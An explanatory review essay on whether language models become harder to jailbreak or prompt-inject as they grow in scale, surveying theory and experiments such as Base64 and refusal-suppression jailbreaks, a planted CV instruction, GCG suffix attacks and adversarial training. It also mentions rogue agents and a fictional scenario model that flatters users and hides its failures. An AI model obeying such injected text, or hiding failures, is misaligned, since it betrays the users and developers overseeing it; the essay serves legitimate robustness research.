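# Does the adversarial robustness of language models improve with scale and capability?

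## What robustness, scale and capability mean, and why they might or might not go together

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Its adversarial robustness is how well it behaves as intended when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. A model can behave well in a million ordinary conversations and still fail on an input written for this purpose.

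People have traded such texts on social media since the first release of ChatGPT. Models have since become much larger and much better at most tests. Whether robustness improves too matters in practice because companies now let models read email, browse the web and act on what they find there. It also matters for a more speculative worry about rogue agents, which are AI agents that pursue their own goals outside the control of their developer or any user. Anyone who had to stop a rogue agent would want to know whether a well-chosen message could still fool it.

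### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refuses to tell a user which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. When the user sends the same question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, the model answers.

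In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions redirect what the agent does. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a harmless example in which an employer asks a model to sum up an applicant's strengths and weaknesses from a CV, and the applicant has slipped in a line telling the model to name this candidate the best fit. The model receives both the employer's trustworthy request and the untrustworthy CV as text. Greshake (2023) described this weakness early on in *Not what you've signed up for* and attributed it to applications that blur the line between data and instructions. The planted line can also be invisible. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, mentions characters that a model processes but a screen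 does not display.

A model should respond differently to jailbreaks and injections. It should refuse a jailbreak, so a model that refused every request would pass the test despite being useless. If it refuses to work because of an injection, however, it fails the user. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the defender two goals, to keep outside instructions from hijacking the agent and to finish the user's original task as far as possible. Progress against one kind of attack therefore does not guarantee progress against the other.

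### Size, capability and safety training

When a company brings out a new model, three things have usually gone up together.

Scale normally means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Some studies instead vary training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Capability means performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, or MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Capability is not the same as size, since better data or more time to reason can let a small model outscore an older, larger one. A third factor is safety training, which comes after pretraining (the long first phase of text prediction) and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore injected instructions.

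Suppose a new model has ten times the parameters of its predecessor, scores 20 points higher on MMLU-Pro and has had another year of safety training. A set of attacks that worked on 40% of requests to the old model works on 10% of requests to the new one. Any or all of these three changes could explain the drop. So could system-level safeguards, which are the classifiers, monitors and filters that surround a model but are not part of it. For agents, another possible cause is the harness, the software that connects a model to its browser and tools. *Harness Matters* (2026) treats the harness as a separate variable to measure.

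Outsiders mostly cannot separate the effect of capability on robustness from the effect of safety training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) points out that models of similar size and generation differ in robustness and in how their developers trained them, and that companies do not publish how much compute they spend on safety. In principle, a researcher could take many models without safety training and give them all the same safety training, but Panfilov and colleagues judged that this would cost far too much and would not resemble the models people use. So even a strong correlation between capability and robustness across released models would not show whether greater capability makes models more robust.

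A cleaner design compares models from one family. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models, which come in many sizes but have similar architectures and were trained on the same data with the same procedure. If a large Pythia model resists an attack better than a small one, the cause must be either size or chance, and repeated runs can help distinguish the two.

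### Two opposing expectations

Robustness might improve with capability because most jailbreaks that people write rely on a false pretence, such as a role-play or an invented emergency, and a model that reasons better about a user's intentions should fall for fewer of them. Such a model should also better understand what its developers meant by their rules, including in cases the rules don't mention. Panfilov and colleagues cite this as one reason to expect human-like jailbreaking to get harder, along with the steady improvement of safeguards.

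Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) take this idea furthest in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a model that could help amateurs design a biological weapon. But the model is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so it isn't much use to terrorists while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. By August the company is assuring the US president that the jailbreaks typical of earlier models no longer occur. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as a future in which AI systems become impossible to jailbreak, a slightly stronger claim than the scenario makes, and note that no empirical evidence is given for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of the scenario is guesswork.

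The prediction also covers only prompts sent to a model on a guarded server. In the same chapter, an outside evaluator retrains Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons and gets detailed instructions from it, so the protection would not hold if someone stole the model. Resisting attacks doesn't imply having good goals either. The larger Agent-3, from which OpenBrain derives the public Agent-3-mini, still flatters its users and covers up evidence of its failures.

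The pessimistic expectation is that a more capable model understands and follows more instructions, hostile ones included. Wei and colleagues offer two mechanisms.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt where refusing would go strongly against the model's training to follow instructions and predict the most likely text. A bigger network has the same conflict because it comes from what the developers reward, which adding parameters does not change.

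The other mechanism is mismatched generalization. Pretraining data is much broader than safety training data, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, models learned to read Base64 from their pretraining text, but their safety training probably included few or no requests encoded that way. Attackers might exploit each new ability, such as reading a rare language or a cipher, and they can combine several in one attack. If this argument is right, scale could make models less robust.

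How much of this applies to current models is uncertain. Wei and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2023, whose training they could not inspect, and they claim that scaling *alone* will not fix the problem. They allow for the possibility of what they call safety-capability parity, in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. If developers extended safety training to each new ability, mismatched generalization would shrink. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether developers can keep up.

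*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a newer version of the pessimistic case, for agents. It argues that attackers often manipulate the context an agent uses to judge what is appropriate, so the usual description of an attack as a command hidden in data is too simple. For example, an attacker might forge a calendar note that a meeting has moved. Nothing in the note looks like an attack, and a good assistant would pass the news on to everyone invited. Greater capability helps here only if the agent has some way to check the note. An agent that infers more from context may even be easier to mislead with false context.

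Both expectations could be right, since a model could become better at recognising attacks while also becoming open to more of them. There is no strong reason to assume that the net effect is greater robustness. Howe and colleagues point out that some things get worse with size. For example, larger models have more often given the wrong answer to questions about common misconceptions.

The attacker may improve too. A human attacker's ability stays roughly constant while models advance, but an attacker who uses a model as a tool improves as models do. Researchers call the difference between the attacker's capability and the target's the capability gap, and often measure it as a difference in MMLU-Pro scores.

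### What an attack success rate counts

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate, nominally the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually report the share of attack *goals* met instead, such as how many of 100 harmful requests the model ended up answering. One researcher may allow a single attempt at each request and another may allow hundreds, and both will call the result an attack success rate.

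The difference is large. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. So a model that resists 99 attacks in 100 is more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. If its developers cut p to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

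Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that went wrong in just this way. A new attack appeared to beat an older one by 89% to 31%, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request, whereas the older one, after a search of its own, had a single output to show. At 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes 98%. In another test they used no jailbreak at all. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak. (Some of the requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.)

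The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they might not be. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, trying each request a hundred times still gives a success rate of 1%. Real models lie somewhere in between. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from each failure and revises the attack in response to the particular model or defence, and so may do better than the formula suggests.

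The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another language model, also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge more often misses successes for one model and more often counts failures as successes for the other. A judge that misreads the clumsy answers of small models could therefore make robustness appear to change with size when it doesn't.

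### Weak models that only look robust

An attack can fail either because the model resisted it or because the model was not capable enough for that kind of attack to work.

Sometimes an attack fails because a weak model does not understand it. In Wei and colleagues' tests, with one attempt at each of 32 harmful requests, the Base64 jailbreak succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6% of the requests. The outcome for the other 91% was unclear, which in this study means that the model did not understand the prompt or answered off topic. A popular role-play jailbreak in plain English, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could follow, succeeded on 97% of requests with that model and 75% with GPT-4.

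In other cases the model starts to follow an attacker's instructions but fails to complete the task. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, planted instructions in copies of a discussion forum and a software-development site and tested web agents on them. Depending on the model, agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of the test cases, counting each case once, but completed the attacker's task in only 0% to 17%. The abstract of the later conference version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence".

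When a model is secure only because it can't carry out an attacker's task, that security disappears as models improve. For example, a hypothetical agent might follow injected instructions half the time but complete only 5% of the tasks it is tricked into, so the attacker succeeds 2.5% of the time. If its successor follows injected instructions only a quarter of the time but completes 80% of those tasks, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time, which is eight times as often. Either the rate of following injected instructions or the attacker's success rate could measure robustness, depending on the question, and a study that reports only one can mislead.

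*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test for agents, addresses this by separately reporting how often an agent completes its user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. Even then, a hard goal can make a capable model look more robust than it is. In one injection, the attacker told a travel agent built on GPT-4o to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also to email out the user's personal information. The attack never fully succeeded, often because the agent did only one of the two.

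*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so a reply may comply with the request and still be useless. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this loss shrinks as models become more capable.

### Kinds of evidence

No single type of study gets around all of these difficulties, and each is good for something different.

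- Mathematical theory can show what extra size would buy under stated assumptions, though not whether real language models meet them.
- Experiments within one model family can isolate size. They can also add known amounts of adversarial training, which is safety training on attacks generated against the model itself. Most such models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Howe and colleagues warn that chance differences between training runs can outweigh a doubling in size.
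- Image classifiers and Go-playing programs have a longer history of attack and defence than chatbots do. They can show how defences hold up over years, and whether great skill at a task protects a system from being tricked at it.
- Some studies vary one resource at a time: the number of shots (example dialogues placed in the prompt for the model to imitate), the time a model spends reasoning, the number of attempts, or the attacker's own capability. These trace how quickly the odds move when one side spends more.
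- Public competitions and independent tests set motivated people against deployed models. They are the best guide to what a determined attacker can do today, and a poor guide to why one model did better than another.
- Developers can run the same tests on successive models and know how they trained each one. They also choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

All of this is indirect evidence about rogue agents. The studies measure whether a model does what its developers intended, which a rogue agent has by definition stopped doing. They don't measure whether someone could use text to divert such an agent from its own goals.

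## Theoretical results on model capacity and adversarial vulnerability

Two theorems differ on whether model size matters for robustness, but they are compatible because they concern different attacks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network cannot closely fit noisy data without becoming very sensitive to small changes in its input, so robustness to them requires a larger network. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions an attacker who can write a prompt as long as needed can bring out any behaviour that a language model has not entirely lost. Their formula contains no term for the model's size.

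### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing many pixels very slightly. To resist this, the classifier's output must change only slightly when its input does. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 10, a change of 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 1.

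Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with p parameters and n training examples, where each example is a list of d numbers with a numerical label. They make four assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, which the inputs do not predict.
- The network fits the training labels more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, so it has memorised part of the noise.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change to them has a limited effect on the output.
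- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

Then, with high probability, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least about

sqrt(nd/p)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the labels are seen. Because the function is almost constant, its chance of matching all n random labels of +1 and -1 is at most about exp(-nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For there to be a reasonable chance that any of them fits the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound that L is at least about √(nd/p).

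Suppose n = 100,000 and d = 1,000. Fitting the data takes roughly as many parameters as examples, or 100,000, and at that size the bound is about 32. It falls to about 10 with 1 million parameters and about 1 with 100 million. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about a thousand times as many parameters as just fitting it.

However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so size is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. The network with 100 million parameters could have a Lipschitz constant near 1, but it could also have one of 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke construct by hand a function with about nd parameters that fits the data smoothly, but the theorem does not imply that ordinary training would find a similar one.

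"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" also compares its bound with real data, in a discussion it calls highly speculative. Earlier researchers had trained networks of various sizes to withstand attacks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters, assuming the images really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it predicts 10 to 100 billion. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion.

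Later work has loosened the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of them, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers several other cases, including data in which each example depends on the previous one.

The theorem's setting is far from that of a deployed chatbot. It concerns predicting numbers, and inputs that are close together in the ordinary geometric sense. A jailbreak can be a page of text that looks nothing like the plain request, and the distance between two prompts is a poor guide to whether a model should treat them alike. The assumption about memorised noise is also doubtful. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network could avoid their conclusion by stopping training once its training error reaches the noise level. A language model that sees most of its training text only a few times probably doesn't memorise most of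 it.

### Long prompts and rare behaviours

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a probability distribution over text, and split it into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 - α)P₊

The weight α is the ill-behaved part's share before any prompt, and safety training should make it small. For any behaviour, each sentence gets a score from -1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

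The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. It also requires P₋ to behave badly whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, the two parts must remain distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence must on average be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than some fixed amount β on a logarithmic scale. Given all this, for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

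(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The mechanism is Bayesian updating. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds that the text comes from P₋ by roughly e^β, so enough such sentences overcome any starting odds.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer helps only a little. With ε = 0.1 and β = 5 (the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models), the formula gives 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million. If better safety training makes α a thousand times smaller, the formula gives 4.9, so the attacker needs less than a sentence and a half more.

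Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts protective instructions at the start, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to their length. If the developer samples 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence, using the same numbers. A conversation is harder for the attacker than a single long prompt, because each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for P₊.

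Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from the copy and fed them to the original. The original took on the copy's behaviour after about three sentences, and a protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would partly cancel the benefit.

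In this framework, model size can affect vulnerability only through α or β. A larger model might have a smaller α because it learned more from its safety training. It might also distinguish more sharply between good and bad behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed for an attack.

The theorem's conditions make it less sweeping than it sounds. A nonzero α is easy to satisfy, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. It is harder to satisfy the condition that P₋ stay bad and distinguishable however long the prompt grows. A model that reliably returned to good behavior after a few hostile sentences might not contain such a component. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a retrained copy as a stand-in. The theorem also guarantees only that the *next sentence* will be bad, and producing one disagreeable sentence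 is much easier than giving pages of accurate technical help. It does not consider system-level safeguards, and a cap on prompt length could in principle keep the attacker below the required number of sentences. In practice, though, jailbreaks that fill a prompt with example dialogues tend to get stronger as the number of examples grows.

### What scale leaves unsolved in safety training

Wei and colleagues offer a hypothesis about training, rather than a theorem, to explain why competing objectives would survive scaling. Their example is InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its training objective rewarded good answers, but it also penalised drifting from the pretrained model and getting worse at predicting pretraining text. So even safety training balanced safety against preserving the pretrained model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may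 have to build human values into pretraining to remove the conflict altogether.

Their experiments give this some support. In one attack, they told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. With one attempt at each of 32 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 22%, compared with 6% when they used a neutral greeting instead. Another attack, which prohibited the usual wording of refusals, succeeded on 25%, and reversing its rules reduced that to zero. The attacks seem to have worked because their instructions conflicted with safety, not just because the prompts were strange.

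The worry with mismatched generalization is that the number of attacks to defend against grows faster than the number of abilities. Ten tricks can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways, and an eleventh raises this to 2,047. Most combinations will be useless, but some work much better than the tricks they combine. The best combination that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of requests with one attempt each, while three of the tricks in it succeeded on between 22% and 34% when used alone. The combinations did not work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow them.

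Training a model against known attacks may not protect it from others. In a study by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. Simple filters can also miss attacks, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. This is one reason Wei and colleagues call for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

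All this supports only the conclusion that a bigger model is not *guaranteed* to apply its safety training as broadly as its other abilities, though it might still do so in practice. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in more than size, so comparing them cannot settle the question. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalization, drawn from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

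### Corrupted examples in the prompt

The most direct theoretical claim in favour of size comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. They study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Their theorem covers a much simpler system than a chatbot. It has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to relate parts of their input, and it predicts a number after seeing N examples of a linear relationship. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The worst-case error is then at most

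ordinary error + C₁ρ sqrt(d/m) + C₂ρ²/sqrt(N) + a small remainder

Here d is the number of input dimensions, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m, the measure of capacity, is the width of an attention head. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the largest shift the system can safely tolerate grows as sqrt(m), so quadrupling m doubles that shift.

The proof is weaker than it looks. The lemma cited for the factor sqrt(d/m) bounds the system's sensitivity in terms of the number of examples and the strength of its prior, and it doesn't contain m. The factor is introduced later, as an assumption about how attention heads scale. Zhang and colleagues verified key derivations with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but this doesn't test the assumptions. The ρ² term is also a problem because it doesn't shrink as m grows, so under their own bound the guaranteed tolerance must level off once that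 term dominates.

They then tested 21 language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to label texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of which had the wrong label. The "safe radius" is the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three runs. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models gave these results:

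| Parameters | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 57% | 47% |

Among the Qwen models, the radius rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT also show drops, from 31% to 22% between the Pythia models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and from 30% to 20% between the Cerebras-GPT models of 590 million and 1.3 billion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen reversal to the 3-billion model's greater number of layers, but the larger Cerebras-GPT model has twice as many layers as the smaller one and still does worse. Zhang and colleagues also report that a power law fits the three smaller Qwen models with an R² of 0.999, but the rounded figures in the table give about 0.77.

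Accuracy with correct examples was the best predictor of the safe radius (a correlation of 0.90 across all 21 models). This is partly built into the measure. Pythia 6.9B, for example, scored only 71% with no labels flipped, so it had almost no room before it fell below the threshold. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong can't be learning the task from them, so it must be relying on what it had already learned about unsafe text. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that models that are better at a task are harder to mislead about it, but weaker evidence that size itself protects them.

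Flipping labels is also very different from jailbreaking. Flipped labels give the model false evidence about a task it is supposed to perform, and it resists by getting the right answer anyway, which better understanding helps it do. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to do something it should refuse, and to do it well. The model can understand such a request perfectly and still comply. For example, it might correctly label a text as unsafe despite four misleading examples, and then write a similar text for a user who asks in Base64. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their scaling relations on real adversarial prompts.

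So the result in *Bigger Is Safer* doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who consider requests that a model should refuse, or Wolf and colleagues, whose attacker can keep adding sentences. The adversary in *Bigger Is Safer* has a fixed budget. If larger models do give less weight to hostile text, an attacker without that limit may need a longer prompt. How much longer depends on how α and β change with model size, which Wolf and colleagues did not measure.

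## A controlled study of model size, attack compute and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the effort needed to attack a model changes with its size. They varied model size and the compute used for attacks and for adversarial training. They found that size alone does not reliably make a model robust. Adversarial training worked at every size they tried, and larger models needed fewer examples to learn from it. But for any given model, doubling the compute for both attack and defense helps the attacker more than the defender.

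Most of the experiments use the ten Pythia models, which had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters after the researchers adapted them. All ten were pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The researchers also tested models from Qwen2.5, a stronger and more modern family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of size is harder to isolate within Qwen2.5 because its developers have not released the training data. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so the models may differ in more than size.

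### Why the study used classifiers

The researchers tested nearly all of these models as classifiers, which read a text and choose between two labels, rather than as chatbots. To convert each model, they replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that picks a label, and then trained the model on 20,000 examples of the task.

Classifiers make it easy to tell when an attack has worked. A spam email with ten strange tokens at the end is still spam, so if the model labels it as legitimate, the attack succeeded and no judge is needed. Small models can also do these classification tasks well. The table gives the lowest accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack.

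| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
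| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. This keeps ordinary mistakes by weak models from counting as successful attacks.

The seventh task is closer to a jailbreak. The researchers gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a test set by Souly and colleagues, and GPT-4o judged whether the models had answered. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused only about 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers again counted only requests that the model had at first refused.

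Like prompt injection, PasswordMatch and WordLength test whether text that a model should ignore can change its answer, though the tasks look artificial. The prompt tells the model to ignore anything after the password or the second word, which is where the attacker's text goes. Helpful and Harmless are less informative. Even the largest Pythia model does little better than chance on Helpful, and an answer that was close to a guess should be easy to flip.

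### Three attacks that add tokens

Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the text, normally at the end, and leaves the rest alone.

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens. If the model still answers correctly, it draws another ten, up to a limit of 1,280 tries.
- GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them one swap at a time. In each round it uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to find promising swaps. It then tests a batch of them and keeps the best. This requires access to the model's parameters.
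- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one by one. At each step it extends seven candidate strings in seven ways each, and keeps the seven most damaging of the 49. It needs only the model's outputs.

All of these attacks search for a separate string for each example. Each example is scored once, after its search ends, so the success rates are closer to measuring the best of many attempts than a single attempt.

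The researchers also adjusted the strength of GCG to the task, so that it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. It ran for ten rounds on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch, and two rounds on the other three classification tasks. Success rates on IMDB therefore can't be compared with those on WordLength, but model sizes can be compared within a task.

### Size without safety training

On IMDB, size appears to improve robustness a great deal. GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. But this task alone is not enough to conclude that scale solves the problem.

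Larger models were not consistently more robust on the other tasks. On Spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. The Qwen classifiers showed some benefit from size on IMDB and Harmless, none on Spam and no clear benefit on Helpful. Overall, size mattered less for Qwen than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of Qwen sizes, and suspect that Qwen's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also played a part.

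Chance accounts for some of the unevenness. Howe and colleagues wanted to compare models of the same size trained separately from scratch, but each Pythia size had only one pretraining run. For their earlier write-up, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, they instead took several snapshots of a model from the last 3% of its pretraining and trained a classifier from each. The snapshots had seen nearly the same text, but the classifiers' robustness differed a lot, sometimes enough to outweigh a tenfold change in size.

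Their suggested explanation is that whether a model ends up robust is largely luck. Training rewards a classifier for labelling ordinary texts correctly. Many parameter settings do this about equally well, but only some of them also resist attacks, and nothing in the training favours those. This fits the theory of Bubeck and Sellke, in which size makes a smooth solution possible but doesn't ensure that training finds it.

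In the safety-trained Qwen chat models, by contrast, GCG's success rate on StrongREJECT fell with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety-training example. They point out that the curve resembles the ones they got from classifiers after some adversarial training.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers did not control Qwen's safety training and had no otherwise identical chat models without it. The task also changed along with the training, from choosing a label to refusing a request. A model that refuses only 56% of harmful requests probably came close to complying with many of the requests it refused, so an attacker could easily overturn those refusals. Looking only at requests that the model refused doesn't remove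 this difference. The experiments in which the researchers did the adversarial training themselves provide stronger evidence.

### What more attack compute buys

Although size had an uneven effect, the attacker's effort had a very regular one. For every model and attack, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple formula. If p is the attack success rate and K is the attack compute, then

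p / (1 - p) = B × K^a

where B and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. Doubling K multiplies the odds by 2^a, so a smaller exponent means that extra effort buys the attacker less. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Doubling the compute would raise that to about 4%, and doubling it again to about 8%.

To compare sizes fairly, the researchers measured K as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target. Attacking a larger model always takes more compute in absolute terms, because the attacker has to run the model at every step. Dividing by pretraining compute removes this effect, so any remaining difference reflects the number of steps needed to break the model. Larger Pythia models took more steps, while Qwen models of different sizes took about the same number.

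The researchers then checked whether the exponent *a* falls as models grow. These are their results for GCG on the Pythia models. R² is the share of the variation between models that size explains.

| Task | Change in exponent per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | -0.33 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | -0.42 | 0.78 |
| Harmless | -0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | -0.08 | 0.09 |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |
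| PasswordMatch | -0.02 | 0.00 |

The effect on IMDB is substantial. If one model had a hypothetical exponent of 1.5, a model ten times larger would have an exponent of about 1.08. Doubling the attack compute would multiply the odds of success by 2.8 for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. But size explains most of the variation only on IMDB and Helpful, and almost none on three of the tasks.

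Howe and colleagues published six more fits of this kind, using BEAST on Pythia and both attacks on Qwen, for Spam and Harmless. In three of them, extra attack compute helped the attacker less as models grew, and in the other three it helped more. The direction depended on the attack for Qwen on Spam, where larger models did better against GCG and worse against BEAST. Each Qwen fit has only four or five model sizes, so none of these trends is strong evidence on its own. The researchers' summary that larger models "often" have better scaling is fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that they usually do by a large margin.

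Expressing attack compute as a share of pretraining can also make attacks sound more demanding than they are. On Spam, before any adversarial training, GCG reached a 50% success rate using about a millionth of the target's pretraining compute per email. For the largest Pythia model, that is about 2 × 10^16 calculations, which a chip performing 10^14 per second would finish in about three and a half minutes.

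### The adversarial training loop

User-facing models normally go through safety training, so the results for undefended classifiers say little about a model that a company would release. To study defence, the researchers started with the trained classifiers and an empty pool of attacked examples, and then repeated these steps:

1. They ran an attack, usually GCG, on some of the original training texts and added 200 attacked texts to the pool, each with its correct label.
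2. They drew 1,000 examples from the pool and the original training set together. From the fourth round on, 800 of these were attacked texts. The draw favoured recent ones and ones the model found difficult.
3. They trained the model on these 1,000 examples and saved a copy for testing.

Each round of training attacks the latest version of the model, so the model always trains on its current weaknesses. The researchers also gradually strengthened the attack, from 8 iterations of GCG's search to 64, because the model soon became so resistant to a weak attack that the attack produced little useful training data. Including unattacked texts helps preserve the model's ordinary ability, and accuracy on such texts usually stayed the same or improved.

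On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against a GCG attack that searched for twice as long as any used in training. On Spam, adversarial training with compute equal to only 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced the success rate of an attack from 50% to below 10%.

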